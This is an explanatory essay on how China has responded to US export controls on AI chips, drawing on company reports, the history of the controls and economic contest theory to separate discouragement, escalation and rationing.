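# Is China Giving Up or Racing Harder? Reading Its Response to AI Chip Export Controls

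## What is being asked, and what do the controls restrict?

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machinery that makes them, to China. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2025 briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China*, officials meant to sustain the American lead in advanced chips and AI and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including military ones. How China has responded is a separate question from whether the controls have slowed it, because a country can try harder and still fall further behind.

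Even a single company's response is hard to interpret. On 19 November 2026 Alibaba, which runs a large cloud-computing business and develops the Qwen AI models, reported capital expenditure of 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) for July to September, 60% more than a year earlier. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) attributes the increase to spending on AI infrastructure. The same evening the chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that Alibaba might have to lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 (a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt), and that its investment plans would also be affected. Wu had announced the target only in September, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026).

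Alibaba's spending and doubtful target are not reliable signs of whether it is racing harder or giving up. Alibaba had spent the money by the end of September, and the American rules that worried Wu came out on 16 November, so the spending cannot be a reaction to them. The lower target might reflect less ambition, or only a shortage of chips. Caixin also reports that Alibaba expects most of its new AI computing power after 2027 to come from T-Head, its own chip unit, and plans to invest heavily in expanding production. Accounts of the call differ on the timing of Alibaba's heaviest investment. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Wu placed the largest sustained investment in 2027 and early 2028, while Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that the company is already moving past its heaviest period.

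### Discouragement, escalation and rationing

The *leader* in a contest is the contestant ahead, here the United States or its firms, and the *laggard* is the one behind, here China or its firms. *Effort* is what a contestant puts in, which can be measured in money, chips or people. These measures do not always move together, because a company that pays more for each chip can spend more while installing fewer. 饶 notes that Alibaba attributed its higher spending partly to more expensive chip components.

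*Discouragement* means a laggard reduces its effort because its chance of winning has fallen. A firm that expects to finish a distant second no matter how much it spends has a reason to spend less. *Escalation* means a laggard increases its effort because it has fallen behind or because a rival has cut off its supplies. Both are reasonable responses to bad news, and formal models of contests can produce either, depending on their assumptions.

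*Rationing* is a different situation. The laggard wants to do as much as before but cannot obtain the chips to do it. Tencent, the Chinese internet and cloud company, offers a likely case. Its president, Martin Lau, said in November 2026 that the new American rules would lengthen the training of the next version of its Hunyuan model, and that they set "everyone back in China", as Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports. Lau described a delay and gave no hint that Tencent wanted the model any less. (Executives have good reason not to tell investors that they are giving up, so the statement is weak evidence about motive.)

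Rationing and discouragement can look the same from outside, since either can lead to a smaller data centre, a postponed model or a missed target. But a rationed firm buys chips as soon as someone will sell them, while a discouraged firm may not. Rationing also ends once Chinese factories can fill the gap, whereas discouragement could outlast the controls. An observer who mistook rationing for discouragement would wrongly conclude that China had stopped trying to compete.

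Rationing can also happen alongside escalation. A company that cannot buy enough American chips may spend heavily on designing its own, and Wu's remarks about T-Head fit that description at least as well as they fit a retreat.

### Why AI needs so many chips

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for computer graphics, and the best known come from the American company Nvidia. A large AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, developers run data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, adjust the numbers slightly, and repeat the process an enormous number of times.

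Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, a task that many chips can share. A training run of two million chip-hours would take one chip about 228 years, but 2,000 chips could finish it in six weeks if they shared the work perfectly. In practice the chips have to keep exchanging intermediate results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. Memory also matters, because a processor does no useful work while it waits for data. The combined processing power is usually called *compute*.

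Running a finished model (inference) is less demanding per request, and weaker chips can often do it. James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the November 2026 rules had not affected the company's cloud business because it mainly did inference, for which a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips was enough. If he is right, a shortage of the best chips affects the development of new models well before it affects services already on sale.

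### Chips, tools and listed firms

The US Commerce Department controls finished chips by performance. A chip above a set threshold needs a licence for export to China, whoever the buyer is. Nvidia's A100 and H100, which were the standard chips for training large models, exceeded the threshold the department set in 2022.

Controls on chipmaking tools act over a longer period, because they limit China's ability to make substitutes for the chips it cannot buy. The critical tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, so Washington depends on its allies' cooperation. The Netherlands has blocked exports of these machines to China, but *Balancing the Ledger*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to late 2023, found substantial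 gaps between the American rules and those of allied governments. Japan, for instance, required licences for 23 types of technology without naming China as a country of concern.

The department also keeps an Entity List of organisations to which suppliers cannot sell controlled goods without a licence. For some listed firms, the requirement also covers goods made outside the United States if their maker used American technology, software or equipment. Under this foreign direct product rule, Washington can stop a factory in Taiwan from making chips for a Chinese customer. Companies can get around the list by reorganising. In November 2020 Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sold its Honor business to a consortium with government ties. The department did not list Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

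Officials can grant licences under all of these controls, so none is a flat ban. Between November 2020 and April 2021, they reportedly approved more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, although both were on the Entity List.

### The rules from 2019 to 2024

In 2019 the first Trump administration barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence, which CSIS says effectively cut the company off from key American chips. Foreign factories could still make chips to Huawei's designs, so in May 2020 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement to any firm that used American technology to produce chips for Huawei.

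The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole, not just to individual companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists new licence requirements for advanced computing chips, goods destined for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment going to advanced chip factories. The factory rule covered plants making logic chips of 16 or 14 nanometres or below (smaller numbers denote newer generations), working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or flash storage of 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial. Americans also needed a licence to help such plants develop or produce chips, and 28 organisations already on the Entity List came under wider restrictions on foreign-made goods. The announcement describes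 the aim as limiting what China can buy and make, which in the terms above is rationing, and does not mention persuading China to stop trying.

Nvidia soon began selling chips in China that stayed within the limits. The 2022 threshold depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so the company cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer, used the H800 for its language model.

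On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed test. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new limit on performance density (performance relative to the chip's size). This brought the A800 and H800 under control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) records a worldwide licence requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, which stopped them from buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. The department also extended controls to more chipmaking tools and listed two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Nvidia responded in November with the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory and suited inference better than training.

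The export controls of 2 December 2024 focused on China's ability to make its own advanced chips. The US Commerce Department wanted to "further impair" that ability, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) counts new or revised controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool. The department also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. It applied the foreign direct product rule to more equipment and chips, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

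Washington has both loosened and tightened the rules since then. In November 2026 it moved to restrict remote access, which means renting chips in data centres abroad. The earlier rules had largely left this unrestricted.

This history affects how to interpret Chinese purchases, because each set of rules left some products available and buyers often had warning of the next set. CSIS describes Chinese chipmakers buying up Dutch and Japanese equipment during the long interval before those countries' controls took full effect. Such a surge may only bring forward purchases that the same firms would have made later, even if it looks like escalation.

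### The actors inside China

"China" in this debate covers several groups with different interests. The central government sets industrial policy and finances it, partly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which was set up in 2014, before the controls. In 2022 Beijing reportedly gave 190 publicly listed chipmakers $1.8 billion in direct subsidies. It can also keep foreign products out, as it did in May 2023 when it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying from the American memory maker Micron. Provinces and cities also contribute money. Jiangsu Province committed $74 million a year to its chip firms in early 2023. Local spending like this may owe as much to local development goals as to rivalry with the United States.

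The chipmakers include SMIC, which manufactures chips that other companies design; YMTC, which makes memory chips; and Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI chips. Whether YMTC seems to be retreating depends on whether effort is measured by staff or by investment. According to CSIS, it was reportedly laying off 10% of its workforce after Western controls on equipment hit it hard, while state-backed investors had reportedly put $7.1 billion into it.

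Large cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent buy chips in bulk, train their own models and rent computing power to others. Start-ups such as DeepSeek concentrate on developing models, using chips they own or rent. Losing access to Nvidia mostly hurts these buyers, but it helps Chinese chipmakers by removing a strong competitor. Lau expects the American controls to speed up the domestic chip industry even as they delay Tencent's own model. Alibaba is on both sides because it buys chips and owns the chipmaker T-Head. The same rule could therefore reduce effort in one part of the Chinese AI industry and increase it in another.

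### Why the answer matters

Some supporters of a large American lead argue that it makes rivals ease off and gives the leader time to test its systems and hold back a dangerous one. Others fear that a lead maintained by embargo will convince China that it must put catching up ahead of almost everything else, leaving both sides with less time for caution. The Congressional Research Service records a narrower form of this dispute, in which some critics say the controls encourage China to develop its own technology, though Chinese policy already sought self-reliance. Rationing chips fits neither position neatly, because it would give the United States time without changing what China wants. That time would last only while the controls held and Chinese factories remained behind.

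## What does contest theory predict a laggard will do?

Economists call a competition a contest when the rivals spend resources they cannot recover, whoever wins. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024) lists patent races, lobbying, elections and wars as examples. Developing a large AI model also fits the definition, since the laboratory that comes second does not get its computing time back.

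In contest models, a laggard may reduce or increase its effort, depending on how effort affects the chance of winning and what kind of disadvantage the laggard has. The result can also differ when the contest has several stages instead of a single round.

### When the chance of winning is a share of total effort

The most widely used model, which the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, works like a raffle. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Let x₁ be the leader's effort and x₂ the laggard's, let c₁ and c₂ be what each pays per unit, and let the prize be worth 1 to both. The laggard's expected gain is

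x₂/(x₁ + x₂) − c₂x₂.

"Effort" here means the quantity that counts towards winning, which for AI can be the number of chips in use. Spending is effort multiplied by its unit cost.

The laggard adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it gains in expected winnings. That gives x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₂, and the same reasoning for the leader gives x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = c₁. Adding the two equations shows that total effort is 1/(c₁ + c₂). Substituting this back yields

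laggard's effort = c₁/(c₁ + c₂)²

laggard's spending = c₁c₂/(c₁ + c₂)².

If both sides pay 1 per unit of effort, each puts in 0.25 units and spends 0.25. If the laggard's unit cost doubles to 2, its effort falls 56%, to 0.11, but its spending falls only 11%, to 0.22. Controls that raise the cost of compute can therefore reduce the number of chips a laggard buys far more than the money it spends on them. The leader's effort also falls, from 0.25 to 0.22, because its rival is less of a threat.

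The table adds some variations. The leader's cost and the value it puts on winning stay at 1 throughout.

| Laggard's situation | Effort (chips) | Spending | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cost as the leader | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Unit cost doubles | 0.11 | 0.22 | 33% |
| Unit cost doubles, winning worth 9% more | 0.13 | 0.25 | 35% |
| Unit cost doubles, winning worth twice as much | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
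| Old price, but a quota of 0.11 units | 0.11 | 0.11 | 33% |

The rows on the value of winning matter because an embargo may change how much a government values winning. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, point out that a difference in costs is equivalent in this model to a difference in how much the two sides value the prize. If the laggard's costs doubled and the value it placed on winning rose by 9%, it would spend as much as before but run half as many chips. Its chip count would recover fully only if that value doubled too.

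The quota row represents rationing. A laggard that can buy only 0.11 units at the old price ends up with the same number of chips as one whose costs have doubled, but it spends half as much. It would also pay 2 for one more unit, twice the official price, and smugglers and foreign data-centre landlords can profit from that gap. A laggard that actually faces a price of 2 already has all the chips it wants at that price.

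### When the highest effort wins outright

In an all-pay auction, unlike a raffle, the side that puts in more effort always wins the prize, and neither side recovers its effort. The laggard can't do best with a predictable level of effort, because the leader would go slightly higher and the laggard's effort would be wasted. Each side has to be unpredictable, so the solution is a set of probabilities over levels of effort.

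Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, set out this solution, which they credit to Hillman and Riley. Take the same costs, 1 for the leader and 2 for the laggard, and a prize of 1. The laggard never goes above 0.5 units, since at that point it would be paying the full value of the prize, and so the leader has no need to go higher either. The leader picks an effort at random between 0 and 0.5. The laggard stays out half the time and otherwise picks from the same range. (In general it stays out with probability 1 − c₁/c₂ and wins with probability c₁/2c₂.)

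When the laggard competes, its effort averages 0.25 units, the same as the leader's, and it wins half the time. Averaged over all rounds, its effort is only 0.125, compared with 0.5 in an even contest. Discouragement is therefore severe, even though the laggard tries as hard as the leader in the rounds it enters. One huge data centre or expensive training run does not refute discouragement. Laboratory subjects are, if anything, more extreme than the theory predicts. Chowdhury and colleagues report that efforts in all-pay experiments cluster at the high and low ends of the range.

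### How each side reacts to the other

American companies announce many of their investments, so a Chinese company often knows roughly how much its rivals are investing before it commits its own money. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) showed that a favourite, the side more likely to win, commits more effort when it moves first than when both sides move together, while an underdog that moves first commits less. *Log-Supermodular Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2024) explains that this happens because the favourite raises its effort when its rival does, while the underdog lowers its own.

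Tullock's model shows the size of the reaction. With a unit cost of 1 for the leader and 2 for the laggard, the leader puts in 0.22 and the laggard 0.11. If the leader raised its effort to 0.30, the laggard's best reply would be to drop to 0.09, and if the leader went to 0.50, the laggard's best reply would be to quit. But if the laggard raised its effort to 0.15, the leader's best reply would be to increase its own to 0.24. The replies differ because extra effort adds most to the chance of winning when the contest is close, and a push by the laggard narrows the gap while a push by the leader widens it.

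An underdog that moves first therefore has a reason to hold back, because a modest effort lets the favourite relax, so low visible effort could be tactical. Shogren and Baik (1992) tested these predictions in a laboratory in *Favorites and Underdogs* and found partial support. Favourites who moved first did overcommit, and underdogs often chose the best available reply.

Kirkegaard shows that the pattern holds across a wide family of models, provided that either side could get the other's results with the same effort. If the two sides use different technologies, the favourite may stop matching its rival. The underdog would then also stop retreating, because in a two-sided contest any increase in one side's chance of winning reduces the other's. Companies that train models on different chips with different software may well fall outside the standard result.

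### How general is discouragement?

Drugov and Ryvkin examined the common single-round models and concluded that they provide no robust foundation for the discouragement effect, the claim that contestants try less hard when they are less equal. Surveys of the field often treat this effect as established. However, Drugov and Ryvkin's conclusion is about the combined effort of both sides, which can rise while the laggard's falls.

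In one of their counterexamples, inequality raises total effort even though the weaker side reduces its own. Each side's output is its effort plus some luck, the higher output wins, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Drugov and Ryvkin assume that the laggard still finds it worth competing. A difference in ability multiplies the stronger side's effort by some factor and divides the weaker side's by the same factor. If the factor is 1.1, the leader works 10% harder than in an even contest and the laggard 9% less hard, so the total rises by about half a percent.

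Another model in the same paper comes closer to predicting escalation. Both sides have a unit cost of 1, but each starts with some effort already in place, and its chance of winning depends on that stock plus whatever it adds. Each side builds up to a total of 0.25, so a laggard that starts with 0.05 adds 0.20, twice as much as the 0.10 added by a leader that starts with 0.15.

Higher costs have the opposite effect. If the laggard's unit cost doubles, its target falls to 0.11 and it adds only 0.06. So a country has a reason to buy more chips if its only disadvantage is owning fewer, but a reason to buy fewer if it must pay more for each one. Export controls create both disadvantages, because more expensive chips this year mean a smaller stock next year.

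### Races that run in stages

AI developers compete over successive generations of AI models and can change course after each one. Patent races are the economic models that most resemble this. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) makes technological progress depend partly on luck. In its main model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same in a two-stage race, with both firms increasing their research if the follower catches up.

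An example in *Dynamic Contests* (Konrad 2010) shows why. Each round is an all-pay auction, and the leader needs one more victory to take a prize of 1, while the laggard needs two. If the laggard wins the next round, the two are level and one more round decides the contest. But two equal rivals would, on average, spend as much between them in that round as the prize is worth, so being level is worth nothing. The laggard therefore has no reason to catch up, and it stops trying.

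If each round is instead a raffle, being level is worth 0.25 to each side, because each has a half chance of the prize and spends 0.25. Winning the next round would therefore gain the laggard 0.25. It would gain the leader 0.75, the difference between winning the prize at once and being drawn level. With these values and unit costs of 1, Tullock's model predicts an effort of 0.05 from the laggard and 0.14 from the leader, compared with 0.25 from each when they are level. Falling one step behind cuts the laggard's effort by about four-fifths, although its abilities and costs have not changed.

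Models differ on how large a gap produces this effect. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) describes two main outcomes in the patent-race literature. Either a slight advantage makes the opponent drop out immediately, or the follower tends to fall further behind. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) found conditions for an intermediate outcome, in which firms compete vigorously while they are nearly even and the laggard drops out only once the leader is far enough ahead.

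The possibility of leapfrogging keeps the laggard in the race. If research proceeds in distinct steps, a follower may reach the next step first even if the leader is favoured in the current one. Leapfrogging can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, since a follower can then catch up before the leader responds. Such delays are plausible in AI, where companies often have internal models that are ahead of their public ones.

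*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) models how a laggard's effort depends on how easily a lead can be reversed. In a tug-of-war, the side that builds a large enough lead wins. As the lead grows, the laggard becomes fully discouraged, even if the finish is still many rounds away, because an early success counts for as long as the contest lasts. The rivals keep trying when the rules let either side lose its lead quickly, for example by requiring several wins in a row. For AI, much therefore depends on whether a new method can wipe out a lead or whether advantages in chips, data and revenue accumulate from one generation to the next. That question is unsettled, and the answer may differ across parts of the industry.

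Rewards along the way also keep a laggard competing. In Konrad and Kovenock's model, the winner of each round gets a small prize, such as useful knowledge or lower costs in another line of business. Once the gap is wide, the two sides compete mostly for these smaller prizes, and on equal terms, so a distant laggard keeps competing and sometimes catches up. Chinese cloud companies can earn money from an AI model that isn't the world's best, so assuming that the winner takes everything probably exaggerates how discouraged they should be.

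A heavy penalty for losing can have an even stronger effect. Deng and colleagues cite a 2014 model by Alan Gelder in which a player who falls behind may drastically outperform the front-runner if losing has severe consequences. Officials who believe that coming second in AI would endanger their country are in a similar position.

In some models of AI development, the laggard races while the leader holds back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI. As the more advanced firm moves further beyond what is safe, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes more likely. In one possible equilibrium, the leader pauses while the follower always races. The follower adds no danger until it catches up. The model also assumes that development has no direct cost, which excludes the higher compute price that discourages the laggard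 in other models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case between states, in which a front-runner that fears catastrophe pauses and a laggard that fears it less tries to overtake.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and meteorologist, approached rivalry without prizes or calculations of advantage. In *Arms and Insecurity*, which appeared in 1960 after his death, each country simply reacts to the other. If x is a country's own level of arms and y its rival's, the basic equation for how fast x changes is

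dx/dt = ky − ax + g.

Here k is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, a is how much the expense of its own arms slows its buildup, and g is a constant for standing grievances. More arms on the rival's side always push the country to build more, so the equation allows only escalation.

Richardson also considered a version in which a country that is far enough behind begins to submit:

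dx/dt = ky[1 − s(y − x)] − ax + g.

The new term s measures submissiveness. With k = 1, s = 0.5 and the country's own arms x at 1, the reaction term is 1 when the rival's arms are also at 1. It rises to about 1.13 when the rival reaches 1.5, then falls back to 1 at 2 and to zero at 3. Above 3, the rival's superiority pushes the country to disarm.

The same hump appears in Tullock's model, where a contestant matches its rival up to even odds and then retreats. Richardson assumed the retreat, whereas Tullock's model derives it from costs. No one can look up s for a particular country, so Richardson's equation can describe either response by China after the fact but is of little use for forecasting one.

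### What people do in experiments

March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested the raffle model on 192 subjects in Munich. In each round, the two subjects in a pair had 600 points each and could spend any number of them on tickets for a prize, which was 200 points in the first 20 rounds and 1,000 in the last ten. In half the sessions, every point bought one ticket. In the rest, one member of each pair received two tickets per point, which put the other at the same two-to-one disadvantage as unit costs of 1 and 2.

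For the large prize, the theory predicts that both players will invest 250 points in an even contest and 222 in an uneven one. Once they had some practice, subjects in even contests invested 260. Weaker players in uneven contests invested only 191, which is 26.5% less than players in even contests and more than twice the predicted drop. Stronger players invested 259, almost the same as players in even contests. With the small prize, weaker players invested 10.4% less, and the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for the subjects' characteristics.

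There are two reasons to be cautious about the larger figure. Weaker players' investment rose from 155 points in the first three rounds with the large prize to 230 in the last three, so inexperience may explain some of the discouragement. Their choices also varied much more than those of subjects in even contests, which suggests that some gave up while others invested heavily. Still, the general pattern appears elsewhere, and Chowdhury and colleagues conclude from several experiments that discouragement affects weaker contestants more than stronger ones.

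Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 darts matches between professionals playing for real money. They used the partly random draw to separate the effect of the opponent from the player's own ability. Here too, a wider skill gap made the weaker player perform worse, and it made the stronger one perform slightly better. Darts scores measure performance, though, which is not quite the same as effort.

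Evidence on races with several stages supports the theory less well. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, a test of the 1987 model by Harris and Vickers, found that leaders did not invest more than close followers, and that the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that average effort was highest when the players were tied, as the theory predicts. People who fall behind seem to try less hard than people who are level, but their effort does not collapse as the sharpest models suggest.

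In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies in an imaginary AI race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more money right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone further won a bonus, but unsafe choices raised the winner's risk of a setback that would wipe out its earnings, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

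The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose unsafe development no less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked at positions in the race and found that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead.

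That finding is fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice and not significant (p = 0.113) when it did not. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development while their rival played safe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The rival's previous move predicted players' choices much more reliably than position did, and players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so.

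The experiment also measures risk-taking rather than effort. Players gave up nothing at the time they took an unsafe step, so the laggards were accepting more risk without putting in more effort. A country could do the same while running fewer chips, so a fall in its compute would be weak evidence of how dangerous its AI development had become.

### When theory predicts each response

If controls raise the price of useful compute and change little else, a laggard is more likely to be discouraged than to try harder. The discouragement is stronger if the gap is already wide, the leader's advantages accumulate, and second place earns little. A Chinese start-up that set out to build the world's best model and had no other business would be close to this case.

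The laggard will escalate only if something outweighs the higher cost. The embargo might convince its government that winning matters more than it had thought, or that losing would be intolerable. The gap might be small enough to close with one good idea, or a protected home market might pay the runner-up well enough to continue. Even then, theory predicts more spending much more readily than it predicts more chips.

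In the separate contest to sell chips to Chinese customers, Nvidia is the leader and Huawei the laggard, so American controls handicap the leader. If Nvidia's unit cost starts at 1 and Huawei's at 2, and controls raise Nvidia's to 2, Huawei's effort in Tullock's model rises from 0.11 to 0.125 and its spending from 0.22 to 0.25. If a complete ban took Nvidia out of the contest, any pressure on Huawei to keep improving would have to come from other Chinese chipmakers or the state.

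## Which behaviours would separate giving up from racing harder?

In a laboratory contest, researchers can see exactly how much each player spends, but nobody outside Tencent knows how many chips it would buy if Washington allowed the sale. Outsiders have to infer what the company wants from orders, prices, delays and speeches. An observation helps them distinguish between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the others.

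Intelligence analysts have the same problem. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), the former CIA officer Richards Heuer advised them to list the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. He told them to judge how well each item distinguishes between the explanations, which he called its diagnosticity, and delete any that doesn't. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University give the example of a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with what. Dhami et al. (2019) explain that the method is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. That bias is a danger here because one Alibaba earnings announcement contained both a jump in spending and a doubtful target.

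### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a Chinese company could buy any chip it liked tomorrow at the ordinary price. A discouraged company would want less computing power than it had planned before the controls, an escalating one would want more, and a rationed one would go back to its old plan. A company's spending might also have changed for reasons unrelated to the controls, such as an older industrial policy, a fall in profits or a popular chatbot. In that case, unrestricted access to chips would make little difference.

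An observer could easily misinterpret the cloud companies' plans for 2027. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources, describes all three companies moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware. Three sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026.

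Rationing fits the fall in investment better than discouragement does. The sources also said that Chinese factories could not keep up with demand, and discouraged buyers do not cause shortages. If Tencent lost Nvidia altogether, most of the money would go to Chinese chipmakers, whereas a company that had lost interest would keep it or spend it on something else. However, the companies had not yet decided how much to move.

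The table sets out what each explanation predicts. The last column is a judgement about how much each behaviour helps.

| Behaviour | Discouragement | Escalation | Rationing | Unrelated causes | Use as a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in money | Falls | Rises | Rises or falls, depending on chip prices | Follows profits and component costs | Weak |
| Investment as a share of revenue | Falls | Rises | Rises or falls | Fairly steady, unless sales change suddenly | Moderate |
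| Chips installed | Falls | Rises if chips are available | Falls or stalls | Follows customer demand | Weak |
| Queues and price premiums for chips | Shrink | Grow | Grow | Grow if the whole world is short of chips | Strong against discouragement |
| Frontier pretraining runs | Cancelled even though chips are available | More and larger | Delayed until chips arrive | Cancelled if the product does not sell | Strong if the reason is known |
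| Reliance on distillation | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rises, because it is cheap | Nearly useless |
| Refusal of permitted imports | Likely | Likely if the buyer is betting on Chinese chips | Very unlikely | Possible during a trade dispute | Strong against rationing |
| State funding | Falls | Rises faster than planned | Rises for chip factories | Rises as planned | Weak without the earlier plans |
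| Limits on researchers' travel | Possible, to stop people leaving | Likely | Possible | Likely, since the practice is old | Nearly useless |
| Stated targets | Lowered | Raised | Postponed | Unchanged | Nearly useless when raised |

### Prices and queues

A company that had given up would not pay nearly twice the US price for a server. According to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips sold for about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China in 2026, compared with about $550,000 in the United States. Some Chinese buyers plainly wanted more computing power than they could get at the ordinary price.

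The Chinese price had been about 4 million yuan in late 2025, but the increase since then is weaker evidence than the premium. The supply of smuggled servers shrank after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an Nvidia partner, in March 2026, so the price would have risen even if demand had not grown.

Old hardware became more expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* gives prices of up to 600,000 yuan for servers built around the five-year-old A100, roughly three times the price in late 2025. Companies were also modifying gaming chips to run AI. These buyers still want AI hardware, though in a small black market a few desperate buyers can set the price for everyone.

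Prices of Chinese chips are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for its Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% above its quotes of two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%. Memory had become expensive, so the increases may reflect the chipmakers' costs more than demand for their chips.

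Customers normally buy less when only the price has gone up, so quantities help to show whether higher costs or higher demand caused a price rise. Wallstreetcn's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价* reports that the chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX expected in June to deliver at least 50,000 chips during 2026 to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By September the figure was 100,000, and Iluvatar was handing over some chips it had meant to use itself. ByteDance's demand for those chips had clearly grown. But it wanted them mainly for inference, to serve the growing number of users of its Doubao chatbot, and a popular product would have needed more chips with or without export controls.

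Huawei also reports a shortage. Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, as saying that Ascend production falls far short of domestic demand. A seller has an obvious interest in saying so, and an admission by another Huawei executive, Yu Chengdong, is more persuasive. He said that China's advanced factories cannot make enough chips for both phones and AI. A long queue is therefore strong evidence against discouragement, but it does not show whether China is escalating or rationing. Customers would have to wait whether they wanted twice as many chips as before or the same number from a factory that could make only half as many.

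### Refused chips and delayed models

If a company turns down a suitable chip that it could legally buy at the ordinary price, a shortage can't explain its decision. Its next step shows whether it is giving up or racing harder, because a company that is giving up buys nothing, while one that is racing harder may commit to Huawei's chips.

This test works only if the observer knows who refused. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2026 Chinese customs held up legally approved chips while Chinese companies were paying triple for old servers, so the refusal came from the state rather than the companies. A refusal can also be a bargaining move. The Standard reports that both governments had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, but none had reached China because the two governments disagreed about the conditions of sale.

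Large pretraining runs are another good test because they are among a developer's most expensive commitments. A discouraged developer cancels a run even though it has the chips, while one that is only short of chips waits until it can get them. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two Chinese start-ups, Z.ai and Moonshot, were in difficulty in November 2026. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers). If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, its major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months.

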